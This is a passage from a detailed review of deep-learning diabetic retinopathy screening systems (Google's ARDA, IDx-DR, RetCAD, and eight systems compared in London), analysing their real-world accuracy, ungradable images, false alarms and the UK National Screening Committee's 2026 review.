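Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, studied how ARDA fitted into this arrangement. Over eight months they repeatedly visited 11 clinics in Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai provinces to observe and interview nurses. Before ARDA arrived, nurses usually emailed normal-looking photographs to an ophthalmologist in batches covering several weeks, then waited another week or two for an answer. They sent suspicious ones by instant message and typically heard back within days. Most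 nurses felt able to recognise an abnormal retina but not to judge how serious the damage was.

ARDA could in principle return a result within ten minutes, but it rejected more than a fifth of the images. Its developers had set a high threshold for image quality to protect its accuracy, and nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. The software also ran on remote servers, so clinics with slow internet connections had to wait for each image to upload. One nurse told the researchers that her clinic had screened only ten patients in the first two hours.

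At first, every patient with a rejected photograph had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. This was hard for patients who had no car or would lose a day's pay. Nurses resented referring people whose photographs looked healthy to them, and some spent time retaking or editing pictures to get them past the quality check. The research team then changed the rules so that an eye specialist would review the rejected photographs together with the patient's records before anyone was referred, as Beede (2020) explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*.

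That change reduced unnecessary journeys but gave some of the image reading back to the specialists whom ARDA was meant to relieve. Some nurses still welcomed the system, and hoped to use its results to improve their own grading or to convince doctors who dismissed their opinions. One nurse had screened 1,000 patients by herself, and Beede thought the tool made her "unstoppable".

### The prospective Thai study

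Alongside the fieldwork, researchers measured ARDA's accuracy on 7,651 new patients screened at nine primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020 (Ruamviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*). They excluded anyone with a previous diagnosis of severe or proliferative retinopathy or macular oedema, and anyone who had had retinal laser treatment or surgery. ARDA gave its result during the visit, and a regional retina specialist checked every image as a safeguard.

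For sight-threatening disease, ARDA had a sensitivity of 91.4% (87.1% to 95.0%) and the specialists 84.8% (79.4% to 90.0%). Specificity was 95.4% for ARDA and 95.5% for the specialists.

The comparison may slightly favor ARDA, because three American retina specialists set the reference standard and American doctors had also graded the images used to train the network. If Thai and American specialists set the boundaries between grades differently, some of the Thai specialists' "misses" were differences of convention. The confidence intervals are about as wide as 1,200 patients would produce, so the reference panel probably graded only a sample of the 7,651 patients, unless variation between clinics widened the intervals.

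The paper gives ARDA's negative predictive value as 95.5%, which does not fit its other published figures. The positive predictive value of 79.2%, together with the sensitivity and specificity, implies that about 16% of the people assessed had sight-threatening disease. At that prevalence, the negative predictive value should be about 98%. The specialists' figures show a similar mismatch, so the sensitivity and specificity are safer to quote.

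Nearly a third of patients (31.5%) received a referral. This figure includes people with unreadable photographs, poor eyesight, or signs of retinopathy, so it is a better measure of the load on hospitals than of disease.

In a commentary on the study, *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, Yuan and Lee (2022) point out that it did not measure whether an immediate result persuades more patients to attend their appointment, or whether the software saves graders' time. They also note that Thailand's usual graders are not retina specialists, so a programme that paired ARDA with those graders might not match the study's specificity. Finally, they doubt that every referred patient could get treatment, and more accurate detection does little for patients who cannot reach an ophthalmologist.

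### Checking routine use in Tamil Nadu

Aravind Eye Hospitals, which had supplied some of the original training photographs, adopted ARDA in a partnership with Google and Verily that began in 2018. Brant and colleagues, most of whom worked for one of those three organisations, reported that more than 600,000 patients had been screened in Tamil Nadu. Google's *Supporting a healthier and greener India with our AI* gives the same number for screenings "around the world", so the Indian total may be somewhat lower.

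Staff took up to three photographs of each eye and used drops to widen the pupils only if none was readable. They referred a patient if ARDA reported moderate or worse retinopathy, macular oedema or an ungradable result in either eye. In hospitals, ophthalmologists examined every patient, and at local vision centres an ophthalmologist reviewed each case remotely. Diabetes clinics offered only the photographs and ARDA's grade.

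About once a quarter, the monitoring team randomly selected roughly 400 photographs from those ARDA had processed for all its users. Three American ophthalmologists from a pool of 20 graded each photograph and tried to resolve any disagreement. The published analysis covers 4,537 photographs, one per patient, taken at 45 Aravind sites between January 2019 and July 2023. The table compares ARDA's grades with the ophthalmologists'.

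| | ARDA | Ophthalmologists |
|---|---|---|
| No retinopathy | 2,652 | 3,258 |
| Mild | 264 | 126 |
| Moderate | 417 | 411 |
| Severe | 123 | 37 |
| Proliferative | 134 | 109 |
| Ungradable for retinopathy | 947 (20.9%) | 596 (13.1%) |
| Signs of macular oedema | 463 | 345 |
| Ungradable for macular oedema | 983 (21.7%) | 822 (18.1%) |

For severe or proliferative retinopathy, ARDA had a sensitivity of 97.0% (92.6% to 99.2%) and a specificity of 96.4% (95.7% to 97.0%). For sight-threatening disease, its sensitivity was 95.9% and its specificity was 94.9%.

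These results are not comparable with the 87% sensitivity of IDx-DR in its American trial, which counted milder disease and used wider reference photographs. Brant's graders used the same 45-degree photographs as ARDA, and Brant and colleagues acknowledge that such photographs can understate disease at the edges of the retina. The Indian test was harder in one respect, because it did not exclude people with blocked veins or other eye diseases that resemble diabetic retinopathy.

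### The "clinically important miss rate"

ARDA graded four photographs with severe or proliferative disease too low, but it graded all four as moderate, which was enough for a referral. Brant and colleagues therefore report that the "clinically important miss rate", the share of patients with the disease whom the system would not refer, was 0%.

This measure is sensible because a patient referred to an ophthalmologist under the wrong grade will still get the right diagnosis there, although perhaps later than someone graded "proliferative". But it reflects Aravind's referral rule as well as ARDA's grading. With the same four grades, a programme that referred only severe disease would have missed all four patients.

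ARDA missed sight-threatening disease in 3.7% of the photographs that showed it, or about 15 of 398, and all the misses were cases of macular oedema. They must have come from the 252 photographs that showed signs of oedema without severe or proliferative retinopathy, so ARDA missed about 6% of that group. As in the 2016 test, the graders inferred oedema from exudates near the macula, so it is uncertain how many of these patients had real swelling. Exudates also mean that an eye has at least moderate retinopathy, so these patients qualified for referral on two grounds, and ARDA identified neither. It presumably either did not detect the exudates or misclassified them as something harmless.

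If the sample is typical, a 3.7% miss rate would mean the system missed such signs in roughly 2,000 of the 600,000 people screened. Some of them would have been referred anyway because of another photograph or the other eye.

The 0% miss rate is based on only 146 severe or proliferative cases, so the true rate could be as high as about 2.5%. Even if ARDA failed to refer 1% of such patients, a sample of this size would show no misses nearly a quarter of the time. Brant and colleagues estimate that ARDA has led to the referral of at least 22,200 people with severe or proliferative disease, and 1% of that number is 222.

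#### Photographs left out of the figures

The analysis includes only photographs on which all three graders finally agreed. This gives a clean reference standard, but it removes the cases that are hardest for doctors and probably for software too. In the 2016 test, graders disagreed far more often about diseased eyes than healthy ones, so the rule probably removed a larger share of the diseased photographs.

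Sensitivity and specificity are also calculated only from gradable photographs. Four misses at a sensitivity of 97.0% imply about 133 cases, but the graders found 146, so ARDA must have called the other dozen or so ungradable. The referral rule caught these patients as well, so they do not affect the 0% miss rate. But ARDA recognised severe or proliferative disease in only about 129 of the 146 photographs, or 88%. The remaining patients were referred to an ophthalmologist because ARDA gave a lower grade or could not grade the photograph.

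ARDA rejected at least 351 photographs that the ophthalmologists could grade. Its developers chose a strict quality threshold, as they had in Thailand, so that the grading network would receive only clear images. ARDA classified 32.5% of photographs from people over 60 as ungradable, compared with 14.9% from younger people. Brant and colleagues suspect the difference is due to cataracts, other clouding of the eye, and pupils that do not open fully even with drops. They could not test this because the clinics had not photographed the front of the eye.

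#### False alarms

Only 50.7% of ARDA's alarms for severe or proliferative disease were correct. Brant and colleagues point out that this is still 14 times the 3.7% prevalence in the sample, and that they had set the threshold to favour sensitivity. Many of the false alarms were probably for patients with moderate retinopathy, who needed an appointment anyway. The totals are consistent with this, since ARDA reported more than three times as many severe cases as the ophthalmologists did but only slightly more proliferative ones, and severe is one grade above moderate.

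The 96.4% specificity, however, does not reflect all the false alarms that accompany the 0% miss rate, because the two figures use different thresholds. A false alarm lowers the specificity only if ARDA reports severe or proliferative disease. For the miss rate, a case counts as caught if ARDA refers the patient for any reason, including moderate disease or an unreadable picture. A healthy person whom ARDA wrongly grades as moderate therefore gets an unnecessary appointment without lowering the published specificity.

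ARDA graded 674 photographs as moderate or worse and classified 947 as ungradable, so at least 1,621 of the 4,537 (36%) met the referral rule. The corresponding number from the ophthalmologists' grades was 1,153 (25%). At most 9% of the photographs that ARDA would refer had severe or proliferative disease that the graders could confirm. The share of patients referred may differ from the share of photographs, since staff could retake a bad picture and either eye could trigger a referral. Still, a hospital planning for ARDA's referrals would need to know the 36%, which is not among the headline accuracy figures.

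### The case for publishing results after deployment

Google has licensed its ARDA system to Forus Health and AuroLab in India and to Perceptra in Thailand. According to Google, these partners aim to provide six million free screenings over ten years once they have local approval. About one million of those are planned for Thailand (Wang, 2025, *Google and Perceptra partner for 1 million AI screenings*). *Google Research at The Check Up* (Hassidim and Chou, 2026) reports more than one million screenings so far across India, Thailand and Australia.

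Brant and colleagues argue that makers of medical AI should keep measuring accuracy after a system goes into use and publish the results, even though the work is expensive. Accuracy can change when clinics switch cameras or take photographs differently, when a camera's calibration shifts, or when the patients change. A software update can also make the system worse. None of this would show up in a trial that ended before the system went on sale. Brant and colleagues believe theirs is the first large published check of this kind on any approved AI device for eye disease. American makers have had less routine use to study. Records covering 107 million US patients contain only 3,440 billed AI screenings for diabetic retinopathy between 2019 and 2023.

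The argument is persuasive, and the Indian data also show that such a check needs a large sample. The headline results pool four and a half years, so the average could hide a bad year. Splitting the results by year would not help much, because the sample contains only about 32 severe or proliferative cases a year. If sensitivity fell from 97% to 90%, that would mean about two extra misses in a year's sample, too few to distinguish from chance.

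## Rival systems tested on the same patients in the US, Australia and England

Trials of single systems are a poor guide to which one is better, because the patients, cameras and definitions of disease also differ between trials. *Test accuracy of artificial intelligence-based grading of fundus images* lists studies in which sensitivity for referable disease ranges from 90.0% to 99.8% and specificity from 63.2% to 99.9%. The researchers used three different grading scales, and one group counted unreadable photographs as disease. Running several systems on the same photographs removes these differences. The largest such comparison took place in London and covered eight systems. Two others, in the United States and Australia, are less useful for choosing a system now.

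### Seven unnamed systems on American veterans' photographs

Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study*, ran seven systems from five companies on 311,604 photographs of 23,724 veterans. The photographs came from routine screening at Veterans Affairs sites in Seattle and Atlanta between 2006 and 2018, and the researchers included those of poor quality. They labelled the systems A to G and did not reveal which company's system produced which result.

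Sensitivity ranged from about 51% to 86%, and specificity from about 60% to 84%. Results differed between the two sites, although both belong to the same health service. One system caught about 74% of the proliferative cases, a smaller share than the veterans' own graders caught. In its 2026 review, the UK National Screening Committee compared the seven systems with human graders at detecting any retinopathy. Only system G was at least as good as the graders on both sensitivity and specificity. Systems C to F matched the graders on sensitivity but raised more false alarms, and A and B were less sensitive.

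The software is now more than five years old, and nobody can tell which current products are based on it. The study is still useful mainly as an argument for independent testing. Macdonald and colleagues, who cite it, note that makers' own studies have given different results from independent ones. A maker may pick a test set because it is cheap and quick to obtain, or leave out poor-quality photographs.

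### Three systems in the Pilbara

A 2025 study compared Google's ARDA, Thirona's RetCAD and EyRIS's SELENA+ on patients in the Pilbara, a remote region of Western Australia. Few of those patients had referable disease, so a sensitivity of 100% is weak evidence that a system rarely misses it.

If a system finds all n cases in a study, the lower end of the usual 95% confidence interval is

lower limit = 0.025^(1/n)

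When a system finds every case, the lower 95% confidence limit is the true sensitivity at which a perfect score would happen by luck only 2.5% of the time. With ten cases the limit is 69%, with 20 it is 83%, and with 50 it is 93%. Two systems could therefore both find ten cases out of ten even if one of them would miss a quarter of such patients in the long run. A small local study can show whether the cameras, internet connection and clinic routine suit the software, but it cannot rank three good systems by how much disease they miss.

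### Eight systems in north-east London

Rudnicka and colleagues tested whether software could safely take over the first reading of photographs in the English screening programme. They invited 25 makers of systems that had, or might have, the European CE mark to submit their software within 15 months, and eight took part. The researchers ran all eight systems on a secure server, using about 1.2 million images from 202,886 consecutive screening visits by 126,365 people to the North East London programme in 2021 and 2022.

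The makers never saw the human grades, and none had used these photographs to develop its software. One of them, NEC Software Solutions, also supplies the program the London service uses to store its records. Public bodies and charities paid for the study.

Staff had widened every patient's pupils and photographed each eye from the two standard angles. About 39% of the patients were South Asian, 32% White and 17% Black. Proliferative disease is rare, so the researchers sampled 200,000 visits to measure its detection rate with about equal precision in all three groups.

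The reference standard was the final human grade for the worse eye, which was complete for 201,438 visits. A visit counted as flagged if the system reported any retinopathy, could not assess the photographs or failed for technical reasons, since a person would have to look at them in each case. The table gives the percentage of visits that each system flagged, by human grade. A flag counts as a false alarm for referable disease in the first two columns of figures and as a correct detection in the others.

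| System | No visible disease (R0M0) | Mild, no maculopathy (R1M0) | Mild with maculopathy (R1M1) | Moderate to severe (R2) | Proliferative, no maculopathy (R3M0) | Proliferative with maculopathy (R3M1) | All referable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 61.4 | 96.6 | 98.3 | 99.8 | 98.9 | 100.0 | 98.7 |
| EyeArt 3.0.0 | 26.4 | 84.5 | 97.8 | 99.8 | 98.5 | 100.0 | 98.2 |
| Eyecheckup AI | 50.6 | 91.9 | 94.8 | 99.6 | 94.9 | 99.3 | 95.8 |
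| OphtAI 2.3 | 13.2 | 66.3 | 87.3 | 98.5 | 92.5 | 98.2 | 89.8 |
| DRISTi 2.0 | 38.9 | 60.8 | 83.7 | 98.0 | 97.2 | 99.7 | 87.2 |
| Remidio | 8.6 | 54.3 | 83.5 | 98.9 | 93.8 | 99.4 | 87.0 |
| MONA | 4.3 | 44.1 | 79.9 | 98.4 | 93.1 | 99.5 | 84.2 |
| Retmarker | 18.2 | 46.1 | 79.5 | 96.7 | 95.0 | 99.6 | 83.7 |
| *Number of visits* | *131,669* | *39,668* | *18,620* | *3,881* | *826* | *1,152* | *24,479* |

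#### What the systems missed

Most of the missed referable cases had mild retinopathy with maculopathy (R1M1). This group made up 76% of referable visits, so each system's overall sensitivity mainly reflects how well it detected these cases. Sensitivity varied across the eight systems by 19 percentage points for R1M1 but by only three for pre-proliferative retinopathy (R2).

The English definition of maculopathy probably explains part of the difficulty, because poor eyesight can turn a borderline case into M1, and the software has only the photographs, without the eyesight result that graders see. Human graders also disagree most about the mildest grades, so some of the "misses" may be cases that another grader would have cleared.

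In Digital Health's *The case for scaling AI in screening for disease*, the study's leader credits the systems with "96-99% accuracy" for sight-threatening disease. That range matches their sensitivity for R2 and R3. Macdonald and colleagues, writing about the same programme, also count M1 as sight-threatening, and on that definition the systems' sensitivity ranges from 83.7% to 98.7%. The "96-99% accuracy" figure also does not account for false alarms.

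Proliferative disease was easier to detect when the eye also had maculopathy. The systems caught 98.2% to 100% of proliferative cases with maculopathy and 92.5% to 98.9% of those without it. For R2, they caught 99.1% to 100% with maculopathy and 89.9% to 99.5% without it. An eye with maculopathy usually has exudates or red lesions near its centre, and any one of them is enough for a system to flag the eye. Without them, there may be only the new vessels or a few lesions at the edge of the picture to detect. OphtAI missed the most proliferative cases, about 83 of 1,978, and 62 of those had no maculopathy.

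Not all of these people were in immediate danger, because R3 includes eyes that treatment has already stabilised. Rudnicka and colleagues also traced what happened to the people whom the software had cleared among 18,887 referable cases with good eyesight. Depending on the system, five to 24 of them needed an urgent hospital referral for retinopathy, and another six to 56 needed a routine one. Most of the people missed went to a local clinic for new photographs one, three or six months later.

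#### Three systems in numbers of people

The makers balanced missed disease against false alarms differently, and the differences are hard to see in percentages. The next table converts the percentages into approximate numbers of visits for NEC (the most sensitive system), MONA (the one with the fewest false alarms) and EyeArt.

| | NEC | EyeArt | MONA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed: mild with maculopathy | 310 | 410 | 3,740 |
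| Missed: moderate to severe | 6 | 7 | 61 |
| Missed: proliferative | 9 | 12 | 63 |
| **All referable cases missed** | **325** | **430** | **3,870** |
| Flagged: no visible disease | 80,800 | 34,800 | 5,700 |
| Flagged: mild, no maculopathy | 38,300 | 33,500 | 17,500 |
| **All non-referable visits flagged** | **119,100** | **68,300** | **23,200** |

EyeArt found about 3,440 more referable cases than MONA and flagged about 45,000 more people who did not need a referral, or about 13 for each extra case. NEC found only about 100 more cases than EyeArt but flagged about 51,000 more people, or roughly 500 for each extra case. If a grader can check a flag in a few minutes, EyeArt's extra flags look easy to justify. NEC's are much harder to justify unless they also serve some other purpose.

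MONA cleared 56% of visits with mild retinopathy and no maculopathy, whereas NEC cleared 3%. In October 2023 England followed Scotland in letting people wait two years for their next screening after two clear results. Many of the people MONA cleared could therefore move to the longer interval with early disease that no grader had seen.

The operating threshold accounts for some of the spread. Six of the eight systems had a second approved threshold, meant for more severe disease, which lowered both false alarms and the detection of referable disease. For some of these systems, sensitivity for R2 and R3 stayed high. The systems also differed in how well they distinguished people with referable disease from people without it. At the settings tested, EyeArt caught more referable disease than Eyecheckup AI and DRISTi while flagging fewer people who did not have it, and MONA and Remidio both did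 better than Retmarker on the same two measures.

England's standard for human graders requires a sensitivity above 85% and a specificity above 80% for referable disease. Remidio is the only one of the eight systems that meets both requirements, with 87.0% and 80.9%. NEC falls far short on specificity, at 30.5%, and MONA falls just short on sensitivity. But the standard was designed for graders who decide on referrals. Software that only has to separate disease from no disease should flag people with mild retinopathy, and these cases would count as false positives under the standard.

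#### Were they as good as people?

Rudnicka and colleagues conclude that all eight systems did at least as well as the programme's first graders on R2 and R3, but this depends on which human figure is used. First graders gave 95.8% of the proliferative cases a referable grade, and every system flagged at least that share. But the systems were credited for flagging any disease, and first graders recorded some retinopathy in 98.4% of these cases. This second figure seems the fairer comparison, since any retinopathy that a first grader records sends the photographs to another person. Only NEC, EyeArt and DRISTi exceeded it. For R2, the equivalent human figure is 99.4%, which NEC, EyeArt and Eyecheckup AI exceeded.

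The human graders' figures are probably too high as well. When a first grader finds nothing, a second person checks only one set of photographs in ten, so most of the first graders' misses never enter the reference standard. First graders had recorded no retinopathy in about 32 of the proliferative cases. If the one-in-ten check had found all 32, nearly 300 more would have gone unnoticed. The real number is probably lower, because some of the 32 likely reached a second grader for another reason, such as the first grader marking the photographs unreadable. Rudnicka and colleagues think it unlikely that their graders missed proliferative disease, and note that first graders in South East London performed almost identically. But if South East London also rechecks only a sample of the photographs graded as disease-free, its first graders' misses would also go mostly uncounted.

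When human graders miss disease that the software detects, its correct flags are also counted as false alarms. Earlier research cited by Rudnicka and colleagues found that human graders miss 11% of mild retinopathy. At that rate, about 4,900 of the 131,669 visits graded as "no visible disease" would have had mild retinopathy. MONA flagged only 5,700 of those visits, so a fair number of its false alarms may have been correct. NEC flagged 80,800, of which missed disease could explain at most 6%.

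#### Photographs that people could not read

Human graders judged the photographs from 5,622 visits ungradable. In England, patients with ungradable photographs have their eyes examined directly with a slit lamp, a microscope with a bright, narrow beam. The published totals imply that EyeArt flagged about 96% of these visits and NEC 84%, but MONA flagged only 36% and returned a negative result for the rest.

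The software may have read some of these images correctly, since it can adjust contrast in ways that a tired grader does not. But a cataract that hides the retina from a person usually hides it from a camera too, and a patient given a negative result would not get the slit-lamp examination. The sensitivities for referable disease in the tables do not include this kind of miss.

#### Age and ethnicity

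Accuracy varied more with age than with ethnicity. MONA detected 90.2% of referable cases in people under 30 and 76.2% in people aged 75 or over. Between the same groups, OphtAI's detection rate fell from 97.3% to 85.2%, while EyeArt's and NEC's each fell by less than two percentage points. DRISTi's rose from 79.4% to 88.9%, but it flagged far more older people overall. Among people without referable disease, it wrongly flagged 25% of those aged 30 to 44 and 66% of those aged 75 or over.

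Human graders also do worse with older patients' eyes. Over eight years at the two London centres, initial graders marked 99.4% of active proliferative cases as referable in people under 30 and 91.7% in the oldest group. Rudnicka and colleagues attribute the difference to cataracts and small pupils.

Within each system, sensitivity for R2 and R3 typically varied by less than two percentage points across ethnic, sex and local deprivation groups. Rudnicka and colleagues take this as evidence of no systematic bias, which the data support for these more serious grades. Sensitivity for referable disease as a whole varied more. DRISTi detected 91.0% of cases in White patients and 83.9% in Black patients. The gap was similar for Retmarker and five percentage points for OphtAI. This variation came from mild disease with maculopathy.

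The racial group with more false alarms differed between systems. Among patients without referable disease, EyeArt flagged 48% of Black patients and 36% of White patients, while DRISTi flagged 38% and 54%. If the White patients were older on average, part of DRISTi's difference would be due to age. A health service that adopted either system would need to monitor that system's rates separately, because a correction that reduces one system's imbalance could make another's worse.

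#### Adding an eyesight rule

English graders already look more closely at anyone whose eyesight is 6/12 or worse. Someone with 6/12 eyesight can read at 6 metres what a person with normal sight can read at 12. Rudnicka and colleagues tested the effect of counting the software's result as positive for everyone at or below this level, regardless of how it classified their photographs.

With this rule applied, sensitivity for referable disease ranged from 87% to 99% across the eight systems. The lowest sensitivity for mild disease with maculopathy rose from 79.5% to 83.6%, while sensitivity for R2 and R3 hardly changed. The rule works partly because the English definition of M1 includes eyesight, so applying the rule adds to the software's results some of the information that the graders had.

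The researchers describe the added workload as slight, which is accurate for systems that already flagged most people but not for MONA. MONA had flagged 23% of visits, the lowest share of any system. The lowest share rose to 35%, which for MONA means more than 23,000 additional sets of photographs for people to grade.

#### Who stayed away

Seventeen of the 25 invited makers did not take part, including Google, the makers of IDx-DR, RetCAD and SELENA+, and the company behind Scotland's microaneurysm-based grader. The comparison therefore has no results for most of the best-known systems. Rudnicka and colleagues suggest that some makers may have feared their software would perform poorly, and that those that took part may have trained theirs on patients similar to those in the test. Either would make the eight participants look better than the market as a whole.

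All the photographs came from one programme. It is large and its patients are diverse, but a system's results could change with another centre's cameras or graders. The software also ran on stored photographs and nobody acted on its output, so the study could not show how graders would behave after a system had flagged half or three-quarters of their patients.

### From a comparison to a national decision

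The UK National Screening Committee, which advises ministers in all four UK countries, has considered automated grading for England twice. In its first decision, published in *Major programme modification* (2021), the committee accepted that some systems were accurate enough to act as a single reader. Three of them, EyeArt, Retmarker and Scotland's iGradingM, had been through good studies in the UK. But the committee declined to recommend a change because nobody had compared a pathway that used software with the existing one, the cost studies were out of date, and the social and ethical questions needed more work.

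During the consultation, the clinical lead of the English programme objected to software that would look only for referable disease. He wanted software to filter out photographs of people with no retinopathy and leave the rest to human graders. Other respondents agreed. One of them, a medical statistician, pointed out that the programme needs to know who has early disease to decide who can wait longer between screenings. Rudnicka and colleagues later ran their comparison on much the same principle, which is why they counted a system's result as positive if it detected any retinopathy.

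#### What evidence the committee asked for

Macdonald and colleagues set out the committee's requirements in 2025. They describe a sequence of studies, each justifying the risk of the next.

1. Researchers run the software on a large store of past photographs that it has never seen, preferably from consecutive patients and alongside rival systems.
2. The software runs in a live clinic without anyone acting on its results. This shows whether it copes with current cameras and record systems.
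3. The clinic acts on the results, and researchers compare the whole pathway with and without the software, ideally by assigning patients or screening centres at random.

The requirements prioritize avoiding missed disease over avoiding false alarms, since a human grader can overturn a false alarm. Researchers must also report what kind of disease a system misses, because classifying R2, R3 or M1 as normal is likely to harm the patient.

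A high rate of false alarms could still lead the programme to send more healthy people to hospital, even if a person checks every case. People tend to rely on the first opinion they hear, so a grader who knows that the software has flagged a patient may see disease that is not there. Macdonald and colleagues suggest hiding the software's result from the graders, and want researchers to measure the effect.

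#### The 2026 review

The committee commissioned a second review after a new proposal in 2024, and the reviewers reported in March 2026. They relied on seven accuracy studies, with a total of 25 comparisons of a system with human graders. Only the London study reported referable disease by grade, age and ethnicity.

From that study, the reviewers judged that three of the eight systems, EyeArt, Eyecheckup AI and NEC, matched human graders' sensitivity for referable disease, including across age and ethnic groups. All three had lower specificity than the graders. In smaller studies elsewhere, Aireen and RetinaLyze at least matched people's sensitivity and specificity for detecting any retinopathy, though RetinaLyze did so at only one of its two thresholds.

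Rudnicka and colleagues estimate that software could cut the need for human grading by 26% to 77%. The 77% is for MONA, which the reviewers found not sensitive enough, so the likely savings are those of the three systems they accepted: 52% for EyeArt, 35% for Eyecheckup AI and about 27% for NEC.

The workload of experienced staff depends on where the software sits in the pathway as well as on how many people it clears. If it replaces the first grader, everything it flags goes straight to them. With human first graders, they would receive roughly 83,000 sets of photographs from the 201,438 visits, going by the final grades in London and including the random tenth of clear sets. They would receive about 108,000 with EyeArt and about 153,000 with NEC. The total number of human readings would still fall, because nobody would do the 201,438 first readings, but the staff who are hardest to recruit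 and train would have to do the remaining work. The reviewers therefore suggest that the three systems may be better suited to filtering photographs before the first grader sees them.

The reviewers found little evidence on the wider effects of automated screening. Four before-and-after studies from Spain and the US measured outcomes such as how many people attended screening or went on to a follow-up examination, but all four had serious weaknesses. None measured whether patients kept more of their sight. The reviewers found no British cost study published since 2020. Members of the London team had earlier estimated a saving of £8 million to £10 million a year for about two million people screened, but that estimate was based on older software.

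The reviewers concluded that there was enough evidence for an in-service evaluation, a trial within the working programme in which the results would affect patients' care. Only systems with sufficient sensitivity, no sign of bias by age or ethnicity, and the necessary approvals would qualify. The trial would test the software at both positions in the pathway and track costs, referrals and the behaviour of human graders. As a precaution, people could at first recheck more than the usual 10% of the photographs that the software cleared. Because makers keep updating their products, the reviewers also want monitoring to continue after the trial.

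This seems the right next step. More tests on stored photographs could narrow the confidence intervals, but they would not show how graders handle tens of thousands of extra flags, or whether patients whose disease was missed return in time for treatment. The case is strongest for EyeArt, which came close to NEC's sensitivity with far fewer false alarms. It is weaker for Eyecheckup AI, because EyeArt had higher sensitivity and fewer false alarms on the same patients.

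The UK National Screening Committee opened a public consultation on the review in May 2026, with a deadline of 3 August. Its announcement, *UK NSC consults on use of artificial intelligence* (2026), states that the committee does not currently recommend automated grading in the programme and will consider the responses before updating its position. No new recommendation had been found by early December 2026.

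## Everyday clinics: unreadable images, local thresholds and disputed cases

Unlike the London programme, many clinics photograph patients without pupil-widening drops, and their staff must decide what to do when the software returns no result or a doctor disputes the result. Researchers in Germany, Italy and Spain have studied screening systems under these conditions.

### Why photographs fail

The diabetes hospital in Karlsburg, in north-eastern Germany, offers eye examinations only once a week. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the system there on 875 patients between February 2020 and November 2021. Staff took the usual two photographs of each eye without using pupil-dilating drops. To imitate a busy clinic, they were not allowed to retake photographs that IDx-DR had rejected.

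Staff could not photograph 92 patients (10.5%), and IDx-DR rejected the photographs of another 228 (26.1%), so only 555 (63.4%) received a result. In the American pivotal trial, 96% of participants received a result, but operators could try again and use pupil-dilating drops. Only about 65% of participants received a result in the first round. Much of the gap between the trial and the clinic therefore seems to come from the clinic's lack of second attempts and drops.

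Ophthalmologists could read only about 40 of the 228 rejected sets of photographs, so an overly strict quality check explains few of the rejections. Google's system in India, by contrast, rejected hundreds of photographs that ophthalmologists could grade.

Hunfeld and colleagues measured pupil size in 141 patients and found that those with smaller pupils were less likely to receive a result. The average was 4.3 millimetres in patients who received a result, 3.5 in those whose photographs IDx-DR rejected and 2.7 in those whom staff could not photograph. Only 32% of patients with pupils under 3 millimetres received a result.

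Pupils shrink with age, by about 0.2 millimetres per decade in the German population survey reported in *Distribution of Pupil Size and Associated Factors*. People with diabetes had smaller pupils, but the difference was only 0.07 millimetres after adjustment for age and other factors. In Karlsburg, the average age was 46 for patients with a result, 61 for those with rejected photographs and 64 for those with no photographs.

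Cataract is the other common obstacle. IDx-DR rejected the photographs of 11 of the 18 patients whose right retina was hard to see because of a cataract. Patients without a result also had poorer eyesight, by up to about one line on an eye chart. Poor eyesight does not itself darken or blur a photograph, so it may be a sign of cataract or of difficulty looking steadily at the camera's target. Hunfeld and colleagues analysed each factor separately, so their figures do not show how much age matters after accounting for pupil size and cataract.

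Photography also failed more often in patients with serious disease. Staff could not get a full set of photographs from 37% of the 63 patients with severe retinopathy in the left eye, or from 34% of the about 100 who had received laser treatment in either eye. Both rates are more than three times the hospital's average. A clinic that ignores patients without a result would therefore miss some of those who most need a specialist.

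The failure rate also depended on who took the photographs. One nurse failed to photograph 15.8% of 474 patients and another failed with 3.3% of 212, while a medical student photographed all 86 patients successfully. The three may have seen different kinds of patient, but the student's record suggests that practice helps. IDx-DR rejected 47% of the student's photographs on the first day and none on the fourth, then 19% after a 196-day break during the pandemic. Each of these daily figures is based on only a few patients.

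Karlsburg's losses are high but not unique. *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence for Diabetic Retinopathy*, a review of systems in clinical use, found that 3% to 24% of images were ungradable, and cataract or other clouding of the eye was a recurring cause.

The percentage of unreadable images also depends on who is counted. In *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera*, a study from Liberia, 26.7% of 3,164 undilated photographs were unreadable. After the researchers excluded people with eye conditions that prevented a good photograph, the share was 5.8% among those with at least one readable eye. Including the remaining people with no readable eye raises it to about 17%.

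Software that accepts every photograph can miss disease in unreadable ones. *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care* describes a system that rejected no photographs, although human checkers judged 68 of them (18.6%) unreadable. The system missed five of 19 cases of retinopathy, two of them in photographs that the checkers could not read. The clinic would have had no warning that those two negative results were unreliable.

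### IDx-DR's results on readable photographs

In Germany, IDx-DR grades retinopathy as absent, mild, moderate or severe. Hunfeld and colleagues compared its grades with an ophthalmologist's examination through widened pupils two days later. On readable photographs, IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 94.4% and a specificity of 90.5% for severe disease, a category that included proliferative retinopathy.

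IDx-DR was much less exact about the grade, which matched the examination's in 54.2% of patients, was too high in 41.0% and was too low in 4.8%. Of the 26 patients it graded too low, only two had severe disease. An ophthalmologist who read the same photographs also gave 23 of the 26 a milder grade than the one from the examination. The missing signs were probably outside the pictures or too faint to see.

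The high grades would create more work. Of the patients whose examination found no retinopathy, 30.5% received a positive grade of some kind. A clinic that refers only moderate or worse disease would not send all of them to a specialist. Some of the grades may also have been correct, because a single doctor examined each patient and could have missed a few microaneurysms.

### Resetting a threshold

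RetCAD, a system from the Dutch company Thirona, gives each eye a retinopathy score between 0 and 5, so a hospital can choose its own referral threshold. In *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data*, Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues (2025) ran it on the same undilated photographs as IDx-DR. Their 1,716 patients attended the Karlsburg hospital between 2020 and 2023 and probably include most of the 875 in the other study, so the two sets of results are not independent. Thirona analysed the photographs free of charge.

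IDx-DR, which needs four good photographs, gave a result for 1,145 patients. RetCAD can work with a single photograph and reports a score even when it warns of poor quality, so it scored all 1,618 patients who had any photograph.

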